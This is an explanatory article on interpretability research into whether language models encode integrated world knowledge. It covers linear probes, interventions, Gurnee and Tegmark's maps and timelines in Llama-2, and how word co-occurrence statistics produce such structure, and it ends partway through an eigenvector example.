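# Structured world representations in language models as evidence of integrated knowledge

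## Fragmented knowledge, integrated knowledge and how activations are read

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. During training, it learns many facts about places, people and events, and researchers disagree about how these facts are connected inside the network. Some evidence suggests that they are stored separately, because a model often answers one question correctly but fails another that requires the same fact. However, researchers have also recovered maps of the world and timelines of history from the internal states of the same models. It is an open question how far these maps and timelines amount to an integrated picture of the world.

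The philosopher David Lewis described a version of this problem in his own beliefs about Princeton in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). For a time he believed that Nassau Street ran east-west, that the nearby railroad ran north-south, and that the two were parallel, each to within 20 degrees. No single map can show all three. Lewis still got around town, and he never believed their conjunction. He explained this by saying that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations. The east-west belief was in one fragment and the north-south belief in another, while the belief that the street and railroad were parallel was in both.

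This arrangement hid the contradiction, but it also meant that Lewis could believe two premises without believing what followed from them, because a conclusion that needs one premise from each fragment may belong to neither. Once the fragmentation "was healed", in his words, he immediately came to think that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest. He reports no new fact about Princeton that prompted the change.

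Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how a person in this state might behave. When someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the tracks if he is on the train. Philosophers often picture belief as a single map by which a person steers. Egan replaces it with an atlas from which the person picks a map for the occasion, an image he borrows from Seth Yalcin. He argues that a single map with contradictions on it does not fit the man's behavior, because the man acts sensibly by one consistent map in one place and by a different consistent map in another.

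Fragments need not contradict each other. Egan's other example is Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether the name was Gretl. Both questions call for the same information, but she retrieves it only when asked the second. In another of his cases, a power cut turns off a man's television and he goes upstairs to check his email on a desktop computer, even though he knows that computers need electricity.

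**Fragmented knowledge** is knowledge that is available for some questions or cues but not for others that call for the same facts. **Integrated knowledge** is knowledge whose parts are connected, so that a person or system can reach them from different cues, combine them, and revise them together. The second definition is close to the old metaphor of a web of belief, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe in *The Fragmentation of Belief* as a single network that connects all of an agent's beliefs and guides action as a whole. Both notions come in degrees, since Lewis could combine many facts about Princeton even while he had not connected two of them.

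Language models show patterns much like Lucille's. The best known is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails when the question starts from B. But behavior alone is an unreliable basis for attributing fragments. Egan warns that a theorist who can make the fragments as small as he likes can "explain" any behavior, and the explanation then adds nothing to a list of the behavior. Researchers studying people have little else to go on, but they can open a language model's network and look for structure directly.

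Their findings bear on whether a model understands a subject matter, which philosophers call objectual understanding, or only holds many separate facts about it. A model with integrated knowledge should be able to handle questions that nobody thought to test, but if each answer comes from its own fragment, a model's success on a list of questions is little evidence that it will get the next one right.

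### From structure to integration

The case for integrated knowledge starts from a model's internal structure. The first step uses a *probe*, a simple model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally.

1. A probe can read a property of an entity, such as the latitude of a city, from the model's activations.
2. The reading reflects something that the model represents. The probe did not memorize it or work it out from unrelated clues.
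3. The code is shared: the model encodes the property in the same way for many entities.
4. The model uses the encoded property when it produces its output.
5. Therefore the model's knowledge is integrated to that extent.

A step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) drew a world map from the activations of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They state that their success at step 1 does not imply step 4.

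Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out conditions that sharpen steps 2 and 4. They count an internal state as containing a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps it to a simplified picture of the world. This is easy to satisfy, so they add further conditions. The world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could have read the same picture from the input data. This matters because counts of which words occur together already contain some geographic information. The world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output either. This excludes cases such as a network that has to report the sentiment of a review, and so must contain the sentiment somewhere. The world model is *causal* if it helps determine some aspect of the network's output.

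The qualifier "to that extent" in step 5 matters, as Lewis's case shows. On Nassau Street he steered by a coherent map that covered many places. Steps 1 to 4 would all have held of that map, but he still switched to a second map at the railroad. A shared code that the model uses is evidence that the facts it covers are connected. Only tests of recall, combination and updating can settle whether the model uses the same code under every cue and whether a correction in one place spreads to the rest.

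### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits a language model's input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of *layers*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two main parts. The attention part carries information from one token position to another, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

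Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it (leaving out some rescaling),

activation after a layer = activation before it + attention update + MLP update.

The running total at each position is the *residual stream*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the model as a set of these streams running in parallel, one for each token. An *activation* here is the list of numbers for one token after one layer. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, this list has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to predict the next token.

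Each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The activation at the first token of "Los Angeles" is therefore computed without information from the second, so researchers studying what a model represents about a place usually take the activation at the last token of its name.

Most entries in the list don't seem to stand for a single thing, such as latitude, so researchers look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of entries. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list several counterexamples. A related idea, *superposition*, is that the model stores more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. On a flat sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right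 angles, and a third has to lean toward at least one of them. In thousands of dimensions, a very large number of directions can be almost at right angles, which keeps interference between features small without removing it. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen for other reasons.

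### What a linear probe does

Suppose an activation had only two entries, and that a model produced the invented values below for three cities.

| City | Latitude | First entry | Second entry | 10 × first + 20 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quito | 0° | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Cairo | 30° | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Helsinki | 60° | 4 | 1 | 60 |

Neither entry alone gives the latitude. The first puts Quito between Cairo and Helsinki, and the second is the same for Cairo and Helsinki. The combination in the last column gives the correct latitude for all three cities. A linear probe is a combination of this kind, and its weights, here 10 and 20, define a direction in the space of activations. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that minimize the squared error over many examples. Gurnee and Tegmark, like many others, use ridge regression, which also penalizes large weights so that the probe depends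 less on chance patterns in its training examples.

Fitting three cities is very weak evidence that the activations encode latitude. Most probes also include a constant term, and a probe with two weights and a constant has three adjustable numbers for three latitudes. It would fit these cities perfectly even if their latitudes were shuffled. A probe on a real model has thousands of weights, so it can fit many more cities this way. Researchers therefore keep some cities out of the fitting and score the probe only on those. If the model's activation for Madrid were (2, 1), the probe above would give 40°, which is correct, even though Madrid's latitude was not used to fit it.

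The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the mean).

If a probe predicts latitudes of 10°, 40° and 55° for three held-out cities, Singapore (1°), Madrid (40°) and Reykjavik (64°), its squared errors add up to 162. The cities' mean latitude is 35°, and the squared distances from it add up to 2,022, so R² is 1 − 162/2,022, or about 0.92. A probe that always guessed the mean would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0. A probe with a negative score can still be partly successful, because it may put the cities in the right order from south to north while getting every latitude wrong.

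A good held-out score does not settle step 2. If the activations recorded only which country a city was in, a probe could learn a typical latitude for each country and do well on new cities in those same countries, even though the model's activations contained no latitudes. A *block holdout*, which leaves a whole country or century out of the fitting, partly guards against this. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews other checks. Some researchers fit the same probe to a network with random weights. Even random features retain a surprising amount of decodable information, so the trained model has to beat that baseline. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the labels are random and the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. They define selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure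 and more flexible probes badly, which is one reason most work on maps and timelines uses linear probes.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

The model and the probe are trained separately, so we can't tell from the probe's training what the model does with the information the probe has found. The property may be left over from earlier processing, or it may accompany something else that the model does need. Belinkov cites an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could learn to predict a property from a network's activations even though the property was useless for the task the network was learning.

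To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, researchers change the activation and observe the model's output. One such *intervention* removes the property by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along that direction. In the toy example, this changes Helsinki's activation from (4, 1) to (2.8, −1.4), and the probe's output becomes 0, as it does for every city after the same subtraction. A second method, activation patching, replaces that part with the corresponding part from another input. Using Cairo's part changes Helsinki's activation to (3.4, −0.2) and the probe's output to 30, leaving everything at right angles to the latitude direction unchanged. If the model then begins to answer questions about Helsinki's climate as though the city were at 30° north, it was using that direction.

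Information that can be read from a model's activations sometimes turns out not to be used by the model. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. They could read the depth of nesting at each point from the activations, but removing the depth direction hardly affected accuracy. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. However, more targeted interventions suggested that the depth information does play some part in where the attention goes. These models have only two layers, but work on larger ones points the same way. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, pushed activations along probe directions in models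 of up to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage.

A weak probe result is also poor evidence that part of a network does not affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found positions in the middle layers where patching the activations changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count there.

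Interventions have flaws too. An edit may leave some of the target property in place or damage other properties that correlate with it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) treats the first problem as a failure of completeness and the second as a failure of selectivity. Superposition makes the damage more likely, since a push along one direction also moves the activation slightly along neighboring directions. A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Li and colleagues add that an effective edit may have to change several layers at once, because every layer can read from and write to the residual stream.

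## Geographic coordinates and historical dates in activations

Gurnee and Tegmark extracted the best-known map inside a language model from Llama-2, and presented the study in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Researchers disagreed over whether models learn a mass of separate correlations or something more coherent. Gurnee and Tegmark took the second possibility literally and looked for a map of the world and timelines of history. Most later work on the subject reuses their data or takes up a question they left open.

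### Datasets and probes

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* uses six lists in which every entry has a location or date. The world list comes mainly from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and contains cities, lakes, islands and buildings whose articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The US list adds counties, zip codes and colleges, and the New York list has schools, churches, bridges and public housing from the city's open data. The other three lists cover historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

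They ran each name through the model and saved the activation at its last token after every layer. For n names and activations with d entries, this gives a matrix A with n rows and d columns for each layer. The correct answers form a second matrix Y, which has two columns for latitude and longitude or one column for dates. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the total squared error, and the second is the penalty on large weights, whose strength is λ. The minimum has an exact solution,

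W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. To choose λ, they left out one training name at a time, predicted it from the others, and kept the value that gave the smallest errors.

Some names contain clues to the location or date that a probe is meant to predict from activations. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", and were rewritten as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state. All works by one creator were kept on the same side of the split between training and test names, because otherwise a probe could date a song by recognizing the band. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it. The activation at "County" can still carry information from "Iowa", and one headline is about socially distanced pilgrims arriving in Mecca, which places it during the pandemic.

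### How accurate the maps and timelines are

The scores below are for the largest model, Llama-2-70B, on names excluded from the probes' training data. The activations come from a layer 60% of the way through the model.

| Dataset | Names | Linear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
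| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

R² measures a probe's errors relative to the spread of the dataset, so the same score can mean different distances in different rows. A score of 0.911 leaves 8.9% of the variation unexplained, which makes the typical error about 30% of the typical distance from the mean. On a world map, that can be many hundreds of kilometers. In New York, a probe can miss by only a few kilometers and still score badly because the city is small. Many of the New York names are also obscure, and the authors expected a poor result there.

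Accuracy rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Some of this rise must come from the model combining the tokens of a name, since the activation at the last token of "Los Angeles" initially contains no information about "Los". Earlier research on factual recall found that the early and middle MLP layers add information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name. Gurnee and Tegmark expect the same components to produce the coordinates. Larger models also do better, with a world score of 0.881 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 0.896 for the 13-billion one. The Pythia models, an older family with up to 6.9 billion parameters, do much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2.

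The nonlinear probes were small neural networks with 256 hidden units. They beat the linear probes by at most 0.02 on any dataset and model, and sometimes did considerably worse, so a simple weighted sum of the activations seems to be enough to recover the coordinates. However, in *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found a consistent advantage for nonlinear probes in two models with under 2 billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, but they averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompt, which makes the two results hard to compare. They also noticed that squared error suits longitude badly, because it treats 180° east and 180° west as the two ends of a line although they are the same meridian.

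Asking Llama-2-70B for a place's latitude and longitude hardly changed the score compared with giving it only the name. This suggests that the model works out a location whenever it reads a place name, whether or not it is asked for one. But putting ten random tokens before the name or writing it in capitals noticeably lowered the score.

### Whether the probe supplies the map

The high scores could also come from a model that stores only the country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The activation for Kyoto would then have the value 1 along the Japan direction and 0 along all the others. Ridge regression could give each direction a weight roughly equal to the latitude of the country's middle, such as 36 for Japan, 47 for France and −14 for Brazil. The geometry would then come from the probe's training data rather than from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this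 objection themselves and expect that the model does have such country features.

One test of whether the activations contain a map or only separate country directions left whole countries out when fitting the probe. Suppose Japan is left out. If the activations contained only country directions at right angles to each other, the Japan direction would be absent from the fitting data. The regularization penalty would then set its weight to zero, and the probe would place every Japanese city at the average location of the training places. If the activations contained a map, the probe should place Japanese cities somewhere near Japan.

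They scored this test by *proximity error*. For a given place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the errors for Llama-2-70B, averaged over the groups. The last two columns are for a second test, in which they left out a whole type of entity, such as natural landmarks or books.

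| Dataset | Group | Group included | Group left out | Entity type included | Entity type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
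| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The probe's error on the world dataset more than doubles when a country is left out of its training data, but it stays far below chance. The probe tends to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. "Language Models Represent Space and Time" treats this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. The paper acknowledges that the model might still have only features that mark which region a place belongs to, if some of those regions cross national borders. A feature for East Asia, for example, would pull a missing Japan toward Korea and China. In New York, the error for a missing borough is close to chance, so there is little sign of a map that covers the whole city.

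Probes for historical dates perform almost as well when a century is left out of their training data, but this test is easier than the geographic one. The missing century usually has training examples on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate between them.

The entity-type test addresses a different worry, that the model might encode the latitudes of cities along one direction and those of lakes along another. The probe would then add up the two and fail on a type it had not seen, but it mostly worked on unseen types. The error increased most for songs, films and books, though the probe still put them in roughly the right order. The authors think the predicted dates were shifted because the three types have different typical release dates.

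They also fitted probes to a small number of *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most. This cuts the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which leaves much less room for memorizing. Probes with few components already ranked places and dates well, but they needed many more to reach a similarly high R². This fits the idea that the order is in the activations and the probe uses the extra weights to convert it into degrees and years. However, features for regional membership could also produce a rough order.

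*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found both kinds of structure in Llama-2-7B with a more flexible probe, using the same lists of US places and creative works. An ordinary probe predicts the date itself. Modell's probe also searches for other functions of the date that the activations predict well, such as one that is high in the 1970s and close to zero in other decades. The function that the activations predicted best was very close to the date itself, but the activations also predicted many others, so the timeline is better described as a curve that bends through several dimensions than as a straight line. After a rotation that favors functions with mostly small values, the five leading functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44. The same procedure on US coordinates gave functions that picked out many individual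 states.

The rotation was bound to favor localized functions, but the probe used only coordinates, not state borders, so the match with the states must come from the activations. The rival hypothesis is therefore partly right about Llama-2, which does encode something like membership of states and decades. It is wrong if it means that the model encodes nothing else, because the model also encodes the date as a smooth quantity. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured something similar, that the model has reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones.

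### Axes from a few labeled examples

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested commercial embedding models, which return a single vector for a text without exposing their internal activations. To make a latitude axis, they took pairs of places far apart in latitude, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and added up the differences. They scored every other place by the cosine similarity between its vector and this axis, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. With Google's text-embedding-004, the scores correlated with true latitude at 0.796 and with true longitude at 0.941. Each axis used only two pairs, and a probe that learns from four places has little chance to memorize a map.

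This method has no separate weight for each country, so it can't have supplied the geometry in the way the rival hypothesis describes. Something in the vectors must change fairly steadily from one end of the axis to the other, but it doesn't have to be a coordinate. A place's score depends on how much more similar its vector is to those of the places at one end than to those at the other, so a rough map will appear if neighboring places have similar vectors. The method put the Statue of Liberty far from New York, which the authors suggest may be due to its many replicas or to the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty".

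They also checked whether the activations represent longitude as a circle. An axis from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan put the cities in between in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.931, even though longitude jumps from positive to negative along that route. This hints at a circular arrangement, which they are still testing.

Feuerstein and colleagues looked for a time axis using State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 and daily news from May 2020 to October 2025. In the better of two models, an axis built from three pairs of speeches gave an order close to the true one (Kendall's τ of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). The news axis worked for days between its example dates but failed for days outside that range. They conclude that it tracks changes in news topics rather than time in general. Jargon and grammar may also contribute. A signal remained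 after they masked years, events and people's names, but they describe those results as preliminary.

The failure outside the example dates is a reason for caution about the Llama-2 result on centuries left out of the probe's training. Most of those centuries lay between ones the probe was trained on, so gradual changes in names and occupations might have been enough to place them.

### Space and time neurons

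Even a perfect map would not show that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs of use in individual MLP neurons. A neuron's input weights determine what it responds to, and its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. They searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found some that track location or date well on their own, across all the types of entity in a list. The model learned these neurons by predicting text, without any coordinates as targets. But the search started from the probe, and a neuron can also track release dates by responding to something that changes over time, such as genre.

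They then intervened on a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates. The prompts named a famous song, film or book and its creator, and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token would give the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token, repeated this over a range of values, and used nine random neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade for each of the three works.

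In another experiment, they set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten places in the text where its prediction suffered most:

- For one space neuron, most of these were about climate, typically where the next token was a code in the Köppen classification. Climate depends heavily on latitude.
- For the other space neuron, the missing word was usually "Europe" or a part of it, after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in".
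- For one of the time neurons, most were the titles of albums or songs, in sentences about singles from the early 1990s.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features, but the interventions support a weaker conclusion. A neuron can make some decades more likely without involving the rest of the timeline, and three famous works are a small sample. The lists from Wikipedia contain only the worst cases, so they indicate what kind of text a neuron matters for but not how much it matters overall. A neuron for "in Europe" is also the sort of membership feature that the rival hypothesis predicts. In their discussion, Gurnee and Tegmark more cautiously conjecture, "but do not show", that these features underlie a fuller model of the world that the network uses for inference.

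### Changing the year a model states

A stronger test is to move an activation along a direction and see whether the model's answer changes by a corresponding amount. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, did this for birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked the model about 1,000 well-known entities and recorded its answer and the activation at the end of the entity's name. They fit a regression to predict the model's answers rather than the true values, which makes sense when the aim is to find what drives the output.

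*Partial least squares* finds a few directions in the activations that vary together with the answers. In Llama 2 13B, seven of these directions were enough to predict birth year with an R² of 0.91, and two or three usually gave 80% of the best score for a property. Principal components follow the largest variation in the activations, whatever its cause, so more of them are needed, an estimated 50 to 100. Neither method found anything when the answers were shuffled.

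The interventions used 100 new entities per property. Each one added a multiple of one direction to the activations around the entity's name, in five layers about 30% of the way through the model. The size of the edit varied in 80 steps across the range that occurs naturally. The table gives some of the model's answers to a question about the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, for two of the six directions tested.

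| Size of edit | Year stated, first direction | Year stated, fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| +0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| +0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 (correct) | 1902 (correct) |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

The years mostly move the right way, though in jumps, and the first direction gives wrong results for large negative edits. Across the 100 people, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the stated birth year was 0.84, where 1 means that a larger edit always gave a later year. The correlation was 0.88 for elevation but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The population of Zittau, a German town, jumped from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step upward and ended at 7.5 billion, roughly the Earth's population.

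The regression's accuracy in predicting a property was a poor guide to how well an edit could change it. Elevation had by far the lowest R², at 0.43, yet the model's answers about it followed the edits closely. Longitude was hard to change with edits, even though the regression predicted it easily.

The edits also had large side effects. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the death years that the model stated, with a correlation of 0.68. That might be a good sign, since people born later usually die later, and a model with connected knowledge should adjust both. But edits also affected properties with no such link. In the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.53 for properties the edits were not meant to change and 0.65 for those they were. The gap was wider in the 13B model. The paper suggests that the smaller model may have a general direction for larger and smaller numbers,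 which it turns into years, meters or inhabitants depending on the question. If so, part of the apparent timeline represents the size of numbers in general, not dates specifically.

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether the model uses these directions for questions that need a birth year only as an intermediate step, such as which of two people is older. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested this in Llama 3 8B. They asked questions such as whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi, and shifted the activation at the second name. For birth and death years, this changed the answer much more often than a shift in a random direction. The result was similar for birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. This matters for integration because it suggests that the model uses the same encoded date for direct questions and comparisons.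 But their measure counts every changed answer, including changes opposite to what the shift should cause. It therefore shows that the direction affects the comparison, but does not show that the model treats the person as older or younger by the right amount.

Modell steered activations along the curved timeline instead of a straight direction, using 1,400 songs, films and books and target years from 1950 to 2020. Modell judged an intervention effective to the extent that the model gave a year within two years of the target. The steering had some success, which varied considerably with the target year. Directions for whole decades could not easily explain such a precise shift.

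In all three studies, the edits worked in the early and middle layers. Modell's edits had no effect from layer 20 of 32 onward, and the effect of El-Shangiti and colleagues' edits faded after about the first half of the model. Yet probes can read the date from the later layers about as well as from the middle ones. Presumably, attention has by then copied the date from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and the model no longer uses the copy at the name. A probe score from a late layer is therefore weak evidence about what the model is using at that point.

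### Weaker evidence for locations

The evidence that models use the dates they encode is stronger than the evidence for places. Llama 3 8B could often state a city's latitude, but when El-Shangiti and colleagues asked it which of two places was farther north, it was right only 56% of the time with the best wording, and guessing would give 50%. Shifting its activations along the latitude direction changed its answers only slightly more often than a random shift did. El-Shangiti and colleagues point out that an intervention can't disturb a comparison the model is barely making. Even so, the model in this case encodes a coordinate (with an R² above 0.8) but makes little use of it.

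In the two smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that adjusting the activations for a city to move a probe's prediction closer to the city's true coordinates made the model better at naming the city's country, and moving the prediction further away made it worse. They conclude that the models use an internal map. But a probe that adds up country features would give the same result, since improving its prediction would mean strengthening the feature for the right country. A better test would be to ask about something that varies within a country, such as the distance between two of its cities.

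### Newer models

Researchers have found the map again in many models released since Llama-2. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) fitted ridge probes to 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. R² for latitude and longitude was between 0.43 and 0.68 in all of them, and close to zero when the coordinates were shuffled. Of the four supposed parallels between language models and brains that they audited, only this one held up consistently in every model. They note that it was also the only one tested without intervention or selection of neurons, so the choice of method was less able to distort the result.

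Their scores are lower than those for Llama-2 and show no clear improvement with size, but they used only 45 cities. Each probe had to fit at least a thousand weights to about 36 examples, so the scores are noisy. Scores at this level would also not distinguish a language model from static word embeddings, which are fixed vectors learned from which words occur together. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), these embeddings reach 0.50 to 0.59 on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, against 0.911 for Llama-2-70B.

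Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, reversed the task by giving newer models a pair of coordinates in Los Angeles or London and asking for a description of the location. They compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than a baseline that picked a listing's description at random, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because similar wording raises the score and even a random listing is written in the style of a listing. But the result agrees with the low scores for New York, and it raises the possibility that a model can encode roughly where a place is when it reads the name, yet be unable to get from the coordinates back to the place. Probes for coordinates cannot test this.

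Chu and colleagues then trained the models on listings from some parts of each city and tested them on others. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text best reproduced descriptions of locations from their training. In areas excluded from training, these models did worse than models that received each location as a continuous encoding designed to reflect how close places are to each other. Coordinates written as text don't reliably reflect distance, since nearby points can differ in several digits and distant points can share many. Probes and clustering also suggested that the continuous encoding made the models' activations more spatially organized.

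## How word co-occurrence produces maps and timelines

Llama-2 learned from text, so the maps and timelines in its activations must have come from text, though not necessarily from sentences about where places are. Writers tend to mention nearby places together, and nearby dates too, so counts of which words appear close to each other already contain a rough map. A network that learns those counts may learn the map too.

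Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested this idea on 50 large US cities. They used text from three newspapers from the mid-1990s, with 3 to 5 million words from each. Their method, latent semantic analysis, counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word, so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. A second procedure placed the cities on a plane so that those with similar numbers were close together.

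One axis of the plane correlated with longitude (0.29 to 0.61, depending on the newspaper) and the other with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). This was a poor map compared with the one produced by 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a sheet of paper. Their average positions had correlations above 0.8 on both axes. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the method also could not distinguish a map from its mirror image, because similarities between cities contain no compass directions. A linear probe, by contrast, gets its orientation from the coordinates in its training data.

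Louwerse and Zwaan then counted how often two cities appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of text. The correlations were similar to those from latent semantic analysis, but this corpus was about 250,000 times larger. Latent semantic analysis needs less text because it also uses indirect links. Two cities that never share a paragraph can still count as similar if they occur with the same other words.

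### From counts to directions

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how word co-occurrence counts produce maps and timelines in static word embeddings.

Let P_i be the probability of word i, and P_ij the probability that words i and j occur near each other, here within 16 words. If words were scattered at random, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The *normalized co-occurrence matrix* M* measures how far each pair departs from this:

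M*_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) ÷ ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

The entry is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as expected by chance and 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times that often. It always lies between −2 and 2.

Methods such as word2vec adjust the vectors until their dot products reflect these statistics. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, proved that a close approximation of word2vec minimizes

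‖WWᵀ − M*‖²,

where row i of W is the vector for word i. In other words, the dot product of two words' vectors should be as close as possible to their entry in M*. An exact match is usually impossible, because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. The best approximation uses the *eigenvectors* of M* with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a pattern of values, one per word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the matrix and changes only in size. Its *eigenvalue* is the factor by which it grows or shrinks.

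Each of these eigenvectors becomes one of the embedding's main directions. A word's coordinate along that direction is its value in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. Training adds the directions one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. Finding the leading eigenvectors is therefore enough to predict the shape that a set of words will form.

### Four seasons on a ring

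The theory's main assumption is *translation symmetry*, meaning that the association between two months depends only on the time between them. January and February, for example, are as strongly associated as June and July. Wikipedia's text fits this assumption well for both months and years, and the association falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

The four seasons give a simple example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0.2 with the opposite season.

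| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8. The spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the summer row −0.8 and the autumn row 0. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The matrix has four eigenvectors:

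| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | Nothing |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 | Winter from summer |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 | Spring from autumn |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 | Winter and summer from spring and autumn |

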